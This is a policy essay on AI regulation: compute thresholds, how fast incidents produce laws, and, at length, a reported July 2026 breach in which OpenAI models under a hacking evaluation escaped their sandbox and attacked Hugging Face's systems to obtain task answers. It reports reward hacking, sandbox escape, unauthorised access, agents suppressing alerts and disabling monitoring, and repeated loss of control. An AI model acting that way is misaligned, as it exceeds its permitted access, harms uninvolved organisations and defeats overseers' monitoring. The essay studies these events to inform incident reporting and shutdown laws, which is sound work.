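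The result is an awkward split between "systems" and "models" that legislators would not have designed if they had started in 2023. Suppose that in 2028 an employer uses a general assistant to rank job applicants. The developer of the underlying model has to meet the duties for models. The high-risk duties may not apply to it, because it never sold the assistant for recruitment. They may apply to the employer instead, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider. The employer would then have to document the design of a product that it did not build and cannot inspect.

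Thresholds for computing have a similar problem. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces it learns from. The base model of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later training added little to the total. Yet the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists R1 among its examples of modern frontier models.

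In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) expect the opposite error, that ordinary models will soon exceed thresholds meant only for the largest. Both errors can happen at once, because a developer with efficient methods can stay below the threshold while another with a large, mediocre model exceeds it.

Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Lawyers and documentation take a larger share of a new firm's revenue than of a firm with billions in sales. The best evidence comes from the GDPR. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps were probably worthless or intrusive. But it is hard to tell whether an app will be useful before it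 exists, so a fall in new entries is likely to remove some good products too.

Few people notice such losses. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments that followed thalidomide. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. But if he was even partly right, some patients died for lack of medicines that companies never developed, and their families had no reason to blame Congress. The same could happen if a start-up abandons an AI system for diagnosis because of the cost of complying with high-risk rules.

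Mistakes in a statute tend to last because companies and consultants build their business around complying with it, and some come to depend on it. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of California's 1975 flammability rule for furniture. Manufacturers across the country met it by adding chemicals that later turned out to be potentially toxic, and California did not replace the rule until 2013. Dickinson and Frazier also warn against requiring audits and disclosures that no official has the expertise to evaluate, because these look like oversight to the public without providing it.

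On this view, victims can still get help while legislatures wait, because courts can apply negligence, defamation and product liability law to AI straight away. Each lawsuit also produces facts that a legislature can use later, as the chatbot cases did.

### Replies

The evidence on whether early laws are hard to change is mixed. The EU amended its Act within two years, and Illinois cut the damages under its biometric law soon after they caused alarm. In both cases companies wanted the change. A legislature may find it harder to tighten a law than to loosen it, although California strengthened its chatbot rules within a year. Passing a law where none exists is also hard, for the reasons Collingridge gave.

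The argument about incumbents is strong against the EU's high-risk rules but weak against the state laws on frontier models, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic probably supported the Illinois law because it changes little about what they already do, rather than because they expected it to hold back competitors.

Drafters can avoid some wrong targets by writing broad duties. The British Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", whatever sensors or software they use. That standard should outlast several generations of technology, because people already know roughly what good driving is. Nobody has a similar understanding of what would make a frontier model careful and competent. SB 53 therefore lets each developer set its own standard, which keeps the law up to date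 but allows developers to choose a weak one.

Legislators can also let officials update the details. The EU lets the Commission change the computing threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its abilities or number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power over which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, much as the Senate in the 1930s had removed officials' power to add habit-forming drugs to a list. California's legislators instead told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year. If the department decides that models like R1 belong in the law, the legislature will have to pass another bill.

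Dickinson and Frazier, who would prefer no new statute, suggest three ways to make one less harmful. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, a compulsory review examines its effects, and a "sunrise" clause delays its start until regulators are ready. None of the three state laws on frontier models has an expiry date. Sunset clauses are attractive for rules that may prove useless, but a divided legislature can also let a good rule lapse, and companies may put off spending money to comply with a rule that might expire.

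The EU came close to adopting a sunrise clause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed the technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and member states fixed those dates instead, so that companies could plan. If the original Act had contained such a clause, legislators would not have needed to rush through a postponement in 2026.

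A more ambitious version would impose a duty once models reach a certain ability. Leicht doubts that this would work yet. If the trigger is a precise test, a developer could train its model to do badly on it. If the trigger is an expert panel's judgement, companies cannot predict when they will have to comply. He adds that politicians get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

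### What nobody knows yet

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much progress to give up for safety, but much of it depends on facts. If the amount of computing used to train a model stops being a good guide to how dangerous it is, the main definitions in all three state laws will fail, and Dickinson and Frazier will have been right about them. California's Department of Technology must give its first view on this by 1 January 2027.

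It is also unclear whether publishing a safety framework changes what a developer does. Companies wrote such documents before any law required them, so a published framework is not evidence that the law worked. The Illinois audits should provide better evidence from 2028, when auditors can compare a company's documents with its conduct. As for the argument for waiting, nobody has measured how many useful products the AI Act has prevented, and its most expensive duties have not taken effect.

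The largest unknown is how much warning people will get. Waiting is reasonable if harms grow gradually, because legislators can watch the first cases and adjust their policy. Leicht thinks governments know too little for comprehensive AI regulation, but he opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. He argued that a new training method can raise models' abilities suddenly, and a legislature that had restricted its own power to act could not respond.

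## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July. Congress had passed neither by late November, and the better-known bill might not have covered the breach.

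### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It switched off some safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do at full strength, and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access.

The models tried to get a high score on the tasks by means OpenAI had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that the models first tried to leave the sandbox around 9 July, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face's systems held the answers, and attacked those systems. No person appears to have told them to do any of this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, two or three days after Hugging Face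 had told the public about the attack.

Covino and colleagues call the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely by themselves. Two earlier episodes came close. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025, but people directed the work. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped from a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then attack anyone.

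The memo also calls the breach a warning shot, meaning a limited incident or near miss that reveals a larger danger in time for people to act on it. That seems right, though how large a danger it revealed depends on details that OpenAI had not published in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how strongly the instructions had pushed the models to score well. If the sandbox was badly built, the breach is better evidence about OpenAI's security than about the models' abilities.

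The breach meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, rare and quickly became widely known. But the victim was a company, so there were no bereaved parents to testify to legislators, as parents did for months after the chatbot deaths.

### Whether any law required a report

No federal law required OpenAI to report the breach. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect, and neither had the Illinois law that Governor Pritzker signed three days before the escape. California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier models then in force.

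SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares each with the breach. Three require actual harm, such as an injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model. None of the three applies, because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited.

The fourth kind requires no injury, but it has three conditions:

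- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models got round their restrictions, but public accounts in July did not establish whether they had tried to hide it.
- This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill on set tasks and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
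- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since a break-in that injured nobody is a long way from a disaster that kills 50 people.

OpenAI would therefore have had a respectable legal argument for staying silent. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would not have helped even if they had been in force. The definition is also logically flawed, because a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or how much the danger has grown, until someone has investigated.

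The European Union's AI Act has a different problem, because its drafters defined "serious incident" with finished products, such as medical devices, in mind. The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added later, uses the same term without defining it for models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not running in a product that OpenAI had sold. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or development before release, which could exclude the more capable of the two models in the attack.

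The code of practice that accompanies the Act is clearer. Developers who sign it, as OpenAI has, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but not about a May incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. When the law is this unclear, developers largely decide for themselves what to report. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

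Ordinary hacking laws were not much use either. The main US statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

### Older laws and the California lawsuit

Officials could still use their existing powers. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, contending that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly (Office of Attorney General Sunday, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The FTC also relied on an existing power to issue its October subpoenas.

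California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

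OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested either side's account.

If the figure of 80 is right, it is probably the most important fact to emerge since July, and it came from an investigation under older laws rather than from SB 53. But the state is asking for only $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 would cost OpenAI $200,000. The total would be much larger if the judge counted every customer who read a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices, and he is seeking a court order requiring the company to change them. For a company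 of OpenAI's size, that order may matter most.

Governor Newsom responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which did not need a vote in the legislature. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but only the legislature can change SB 53's list of reportable incidents, and its 2026 session ended in August.

### Bills that were older than the breach

Congress was working on several of these bills before OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) both appeared two days after the announcement. But a date stamp on the Kill Switch Act's text shows that the bill existed by 13 July, when the attack was ending and the public did not yet know about it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger June draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to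 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A Senate bill on tracking AI incidents, listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), appeared on the day of the announcement. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) dates from 25 June, two weeks before the escape.

Having drafts ready is normal and mostly useful, as the food and drug bill of the 1930s showed. But a draft may not fit the event that brings it attention, and its sponsors have little time to check.

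The earliest of these bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, fits the breach best. Sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce if a model tried to get round safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one was injured. It exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in ordinary use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act similarly there. The exemption would not cover an unplanned attack on another company.

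Moran's bill also covers near misses. A developer would have to report an event that was likely to cause serious harm if only luck or someone else's intervention prevented that harm. If Hugging Face had blocked the models before they got in, OpenAI might still have had to report the attempt.

A much larger bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, but stolen models and loss of control would count even without an injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would have to say whether it arose from a company's internal use of a model. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess their safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development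 or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The breach would probably count as a "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill does not define the phrase. The bill's weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold that determines which models it covers but not lower it, so they could not use the bill to regulate an efficient model like DeepSeek's R1 that falls below the threshold.

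### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act and introduced it with Moran. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order.

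Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two ways the bill appears not to match the breach. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

The second mismatch is smaller than it looks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes the condition about offering technology to third parties in its definition of a covered *company*, but defines a covered *technology* as any AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. So a company that qualifies because of one product seems to have duties for its other large systems too, including unreleased ones.

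The revenue test could cause more trouble. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, a new model could not bring its developer under the bill in the calendar year it went on sale, because it had earned nothing the year before. If the phrase covers a company's whole line of models, OpenAI easily qualifies. The department would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and could fix the problem then.

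A court could go either way on whether the testing exclusion covers the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the models were still working on its evaluation, since they attacked to get the answers. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as testing "in a controlled environment". The environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not be controlled. The government has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of "testing", because Hugging Face's servers were not part of anyone's test.

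Without the exclusion, the breach would probably qualify as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The damage it did would not be enough to qualify, because the threshold is ten deaths or $100 million in losses.

Excluding tests is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and companies might test less if they had to report every success. A short amendment could keep that protection for most tests and still cover the breach by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

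Coverage would not have stopped the attack, however. The attack ended on 13 July, at least five days before OpenAI found evidence of the escape, so the company did not know in time that it needed to shut the models down. The department could act only after deciding that an incident had occurred. An order might still have been useful after the attack, because it would have required OpenAI to preserve the models and their activity logs for investigators.

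The table compares the reporting duties as if each had applied in July. The deadlines run from 18 July, the earlier of the two dates on which OpenAI may have found evidence.

| Law or bill | Status in late November 2026 | Did the breach qualify? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably not | 2 August |
| EU code of practice | In use by developers who signed it | Probably | 23 July |
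| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not passed | Yes, if officials had designated the models | 25 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Unclear | 2 August |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Probably | 21 July |

OpenAI published its account on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have produced a report sooner. The laws would have made a difference if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, or if officials had wanted details it left out.

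### What better reporting rules would require

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report theft or loss of control even when no one is hurt. Because developers and officials can disagree about what counts as "loss of control", they also want developers to report any other event that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such an event might be unexpected, show a model's advanced ability in biology or hacking, or expose a security failure.

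That aim is sensible, but it is vague as a legal duty, because a company's lawyers would struggle to say which events would change a stranger's mind. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency the power to write and revise detailed rules, so that companies can stop reporting events that everyone already understands. California's legislators have been reluctant to delegate that much authority. They removed the attorney general's power to change which developers SB 53 covers.

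They also want the laws to focus more on models that companies use internally and less on products. A developer's strongest model is usually not yet available to the public, and the developer's staff may run it with fewer safeguards. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress start by asking every laboratory how often its models exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and whom it told. Congress could ask this at a hearing without passing a law.

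Even when the existing laws apply, they require companies to report very little. A report under SB 53 must include little more than a date and a short summary. Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal models, although federal agencies are much better placed to judge a threat to national security. To limit the burden of fuller reports, Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies send a brief notice first and the details after they have dealt with the emergency. For less urgent events, companies could file periodic reports.

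Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI published reports on the breach, and in November California sued it. Moran's bill tries to solve this by barring governments from using a developer's report to regulate or penalise that developer, though they could still act on evidence found independently. This is a major drawback, since an official might read about a serious failure and be unable to use the report to correct it by regulation. The bill does let agencies use reports to respond to a danger to public safety, and the protection may well be worth having if developers would otherwise stay silent.

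### Why Congress had passed nothing by late November

By September, the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI models were outpacing safety measures. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. On 15 September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's "increasingly urgent warnings" were meeting political intransigence in Washington.

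The immediate obstacle was time, since Congress had only a few working weeks before the elections of 3 November. On 15 September, three senators had or were planning AI bills, but no votes were scheduled, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to install a shutdown mechanism that they would control themselves. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it.

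Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his bill without debate, which it can do only if no senator objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI law would otherwise be impossible before the election and probably after it too. The Senate blocked the bill, but since one objection is enough to do that, the failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported the idea.

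President Trump also opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and they lost both chambers. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that he may have to reconsider, because AI is one of the few subjects the parties cooperate on. An advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told her that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster they oppose safety, so the figure is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

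Some critics object to kill switches on their merits. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" do not yet exist, and that Congress should require monitoring instead. The July breach mostly supports him. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI's main failure after the escape was taking so long to notice. But monitoring can fail too. According to Boone, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lieu's bill would treat that as a loss of control. Monitoring also works best alongside a shutdown mechanism, because a company that detects a problem needs a way to stop it.

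By November, attention had begun to shift to a run of technical outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. On 18 November, officials defended their response to the outages before the House Homeland Security Committee, which also has Lieu's bill, and said the outages were not a cyberattack.

### The dispute over state laws

The longest-running obstacle is preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. AI companies want one national rule. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would give them much of that by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have displaced state rules for three years.

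Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard. He wants that standard to be a floor that states may exceed, and told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a ceiling. A federal floor requiring incident reports within 72 hours would override California's 15-day limit, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours, which a 72-hour ceiling would prohibit.

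The public would lose little at first from a federal ceiling on incident-reporting rules, because the FRONTIER Act's definition is wider than California's and its deadline is shorter. But if another breach later exposed a gap in the federal definition, states could not fill it, and Congress might need years to do so. States acted before Congress on sexual deepfakes, biometric data, chatbots and frontier models. Without a ceiling, however, a developer could have to satisfy 50 different definitions during an emergency, leaving it less time to deal with the emergency, and a state agency may not have the expertise to understand the reports it receives.

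Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones, though she had not released the text of a new bill by the end of the month. Her new position is closer to Lieu's and further from what the industry wants, so it may lose the bill Republican votes.

The election probably made a compromise less likely in 2026. House Democrats will control the agenda from January, and they have little reason to accept a ceiling in December if they expect better terms a month later. On 18 November they chose Lieu as chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

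Lieu still wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends, and he told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done". By 19 October the bill had no recorded votes and 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The FRONTIER Act was also still in committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

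## How often incidents produce laws, and how long it takes

The table lists the main cases from fastest to slowest, then a set of bills that had not passed and a law that no incident prompted. Times are measured in months from the incident that moved lawmakers to the first binding duty. Figures in parentheses count from the first known harm instead. A court settlement produced Detroit's rules and an agency issued the crash-reporting order, so neither needed a legislative vote.

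| Rule | First known harm | Incident that moved lawmakers | Enacted | First duty in force | Months | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety review of new drugs | Before 1937, from other drugs | Elixir sulfanilamide, September 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 | 10 | Drugs already on sale |
| EU ban on nudification tools | June 2019 | Grok's images, from 31 December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 (89) | People who run a model privately |
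| Illinois biometric law | None known | Pay By Touch bankruptcy, late 2007 | October 2008 | October 2008 | Under 12 | Government agencies |
| US ban on publishing sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | School cases, October 2023 | May 2025 | May 2025 | 20 (89) | Making an image without publishing it |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | November 2023 | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 22 (26) | Encouraging violence |
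| California's AB 1777 on driverless cars | By August 2023 | Cruise crash, October 2023 | September 2024 | July 2026 | 33 (at least 34) | Checking for a person under the car |
| US crash-reporting order | May 2016, a death involving Tesla's Autopilot | Elaine Herzberg's death, March 2018 | June 2021 | June 2021 | 39 (62) | Any test of how well the cars drive |
| Detroit's facial recognition rules | January 2020 | Robert Williams's arrest, January 2020 | June 2024 | June 2024 | 53 | Every other police force |
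| EU ban on scraping faces | About 2017 | Clearview exposé, January 2020 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 60 (about 90) | Databases that already existed |
| Federal bills on frontier models | – | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Not passed by late November 2026 | – | Over 4 so far | – |
| California's SB 53 on frontier models | – | None | September 2025 | January 2026 | – | Most near misses |

For the seven rules that followed an AI incident, the median is 33 months.

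### What separates fast rules from slow ones

Most of the fastest rules started from an existing draft. Congress had argued over its food and drug bill for four years before the poisonings, and EU negotiators could add the nudification ban to an amendment already in progress. Some fast rules were also broad. Illinois took less than a year to pass a law covering almost every commercial use of a face or fingerprint, while AB 1777 took 33 months and would not have prevented the crash that preceded it.

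Much of the delay can come after the vote. AB 1777 became law about a year after the Cruise crash, but its main duties were set to begin 21 months after that, so nearly two-thirds of the total delay came after enactment. SB 243 took effect less than three months after the governor signed it. The wait after enactment is the easiest part of the delay to shorten, because legislators choose the effective date.

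Another possible explanation is who controls the technology. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports significant shifts in recorded risk after events in the history of deepfakes, but no comparable pattern after 17 events in the history of driverless cars, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. It attributes this difference to the fact that an identifiable company can stop its cars after a fatal crash, whereas nobody can stop anonymous users from making deepfakes. With only 17 driverless-car events, the test could easily have missed a real change. The explanation also fits companies' pauses better than it fits laws, since both driverless-car rules in the table took longer to follow the incidents that prompted them than either deepfake rule did.

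### Most incidents change no law

Nearly every case in the table is well known because a rule followed, so the table cannot show how often rules follow incidents. Researchers have to estimate that by starting with a list of incidents and counting how many were followed by a rule.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,060 incidents that volunteers recorded in AIAAIC, a public repository, before December 2024. A change in law or policy followed 79 of them, or 7.45%. Regulators or governments took part in 54 of these changes and AI companies in 29. The category is broad enough to include TikTok publishing its privacy policy in Dutch. By this count, governments changed a law or policy after about 5% of incidents and passed new statutes after fewer still. The statutes include a South Korean ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes, which followed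 a journalist's exposé of such images in schools.

To get these figures, Xiao and colleagues developed ten categories of response from 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to apply them to the whole collection. For each incident, the model listed who had done what afterward, chose the categories that applied, and gave its evidence. Its labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time overall and 95% of the time for law and policy changes.

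The 7.45% is a rough figure because the model's 95% accuracy means only that it got 19 of 20 test cases right, ten with a change and ten without. If it missed a change in 5% of the 981 incidents where it recorded none, the true total would be about 128, or 12% of incidents, assuming all 79 recorded changes were real. A random check of ten of those 981 incidents would still find no mistake about 60% of the time.

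The count also stopped too early to capture some laws. It includes Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death but not SB 243, which California passed ten months after the cut-off. On the other hand, the repository relies on news reports, so it misses many obscure harms, which presumably lead to even fewer laws.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, report a much higher figure for the much broader category of legal, regulatory or enforcement action. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the responses each article described. The model found no responses in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident, and sorted the responses in 6,893 of the others into 32 types. Such action appeared in between 33.5% and 44.6% of these classified entries, depending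 on the database, which is at most 32% of all the entries.

This category combines new statutes with lawsuits, arrests, investigations and fines, so it cannot be used to calculate how often incidents lead to laws. The articles were also the first ones linked to each incident, and one written the week after a crash cannot report a law passed two years later. Popchanovska and colleagues add that lawsuits and fines get more news coverage than repairs companies make internally, and that they did not remove duplicates when an incident appeared in more than one database.

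Their labels are fairly consistent. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two coders shared, divided by the number of different labels either used. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. This is good evidence that the model applied the labels about as people would, but it doesn't show that the articles were complete.

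The two studies are compatible, because authorities often respond to an incident with powers they already have. In Xiao and colleagues' data, regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, imposed penalties or similar consequences in 101, and changed a law or policy in 54.

A low rate of new laws is not necessarily a failure, since many incidents are minor and existing law may cover others. Researchers know little about how often existing law applies. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), studies rarely test whether an incident triggers specific existing legal duties. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards (2025) examined 962 incidents to find patterns in how developers, victims and lawmakers respond, but focused on those that had drawn a public response. That focus is sensible for studying responsibility, but it makes the sample unrepresentative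 for estimating how often incidents lead to laws.

### Which disasters change policy

Research on natural disasters also suggests that harm alone is a poor predictor of reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in their disaster policies up to 2015. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. Most reported some improvement, but countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the rest. Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none, although both are rich countries and their disasters were similarly severe by the study's measures.

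Governments may score themselves too generously, and a national average can hide an important reform that followed one famous flood. Still, the study avoids the main weakness of case histories because it includes countries where a disaster led to no reform.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some events change policy. Earthquakes tended to produce measures that reduce future damage, such as stricter building codes, while hurricanes mostly produced relief money. Reda explains in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy* that scientists were already working on earthquakes before they struck, but no comparable group was pressing for measures to prevent hurricane damage. Birkland also found that events affecting more people did not put more pressure on officials.

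Both findings fit the AI cases fairly well. Grok's images affected far more people than the chatbot deaths did, but two families with organised allies achieved more with California's legislators than most deepfake victims had in years. Organised support is not enough by itself, though, as Detroit's rules took 53 months even with the ACLU supporting Robert Williams.

Even when a disaster does change policy, the change may not suit the problem, so a study that only counts laws can mistake a poor response for a successful one. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks of September 11, 2001 revealed little wrong with American emergency management. Congress still moved the federal disaster agency into a new department focused on terrorism, which he thinks significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

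### Counting from a new technology

The lag looks different when measured from a technology's appearance rather than from the harm it does. One independent analyst, writing in 2026, chose six AI milestones, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and coded by hand when China, the EU, the UK and the US first had binding rules for each. The median lag was 10.2 months in China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months in the EU. The UK and the US had no median because most of their responses were still unfinished when the data ended in December 2025.

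China was the fastest on every milestone with a finished response, but its median rose to 31 months when the analyst grouped the milestones differently, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. One regulation can also count several times. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and the data include both the 8.5 months since ChatGPT's release and the 5 months since GPT-4's. The 5-month interval is weak evidence of how fast China reacted to GPT-4, because officials published a draft four weeks after GPT-4 came out and had probably started work before the release.

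### Italy and the first responses to ChatGPT

The analyst also concluded that governments respond fastest when they can use laws they already have. The first responses to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, are a rough test of that conclusion.

Italy's data protection authority acted first, under the GDPR. On 20 March 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. Popchanovska and colleagues write that the authority gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI said it believed it was already complying, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored the service that spring after fixing several of the problems.

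| Response | Days after ChatGPT's release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to OpenAI | 120 | Existing data protection law |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | 258 | New rules under existing laws |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 334 | Existing powers, including a 1950 defence production law |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | A new law, with no duties in force yet |

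The order of the table supports the idea that standing powers save time. The EU took the longest, and its time rises to 32 months if measured to the date its first duties for general-purpose models began.

 

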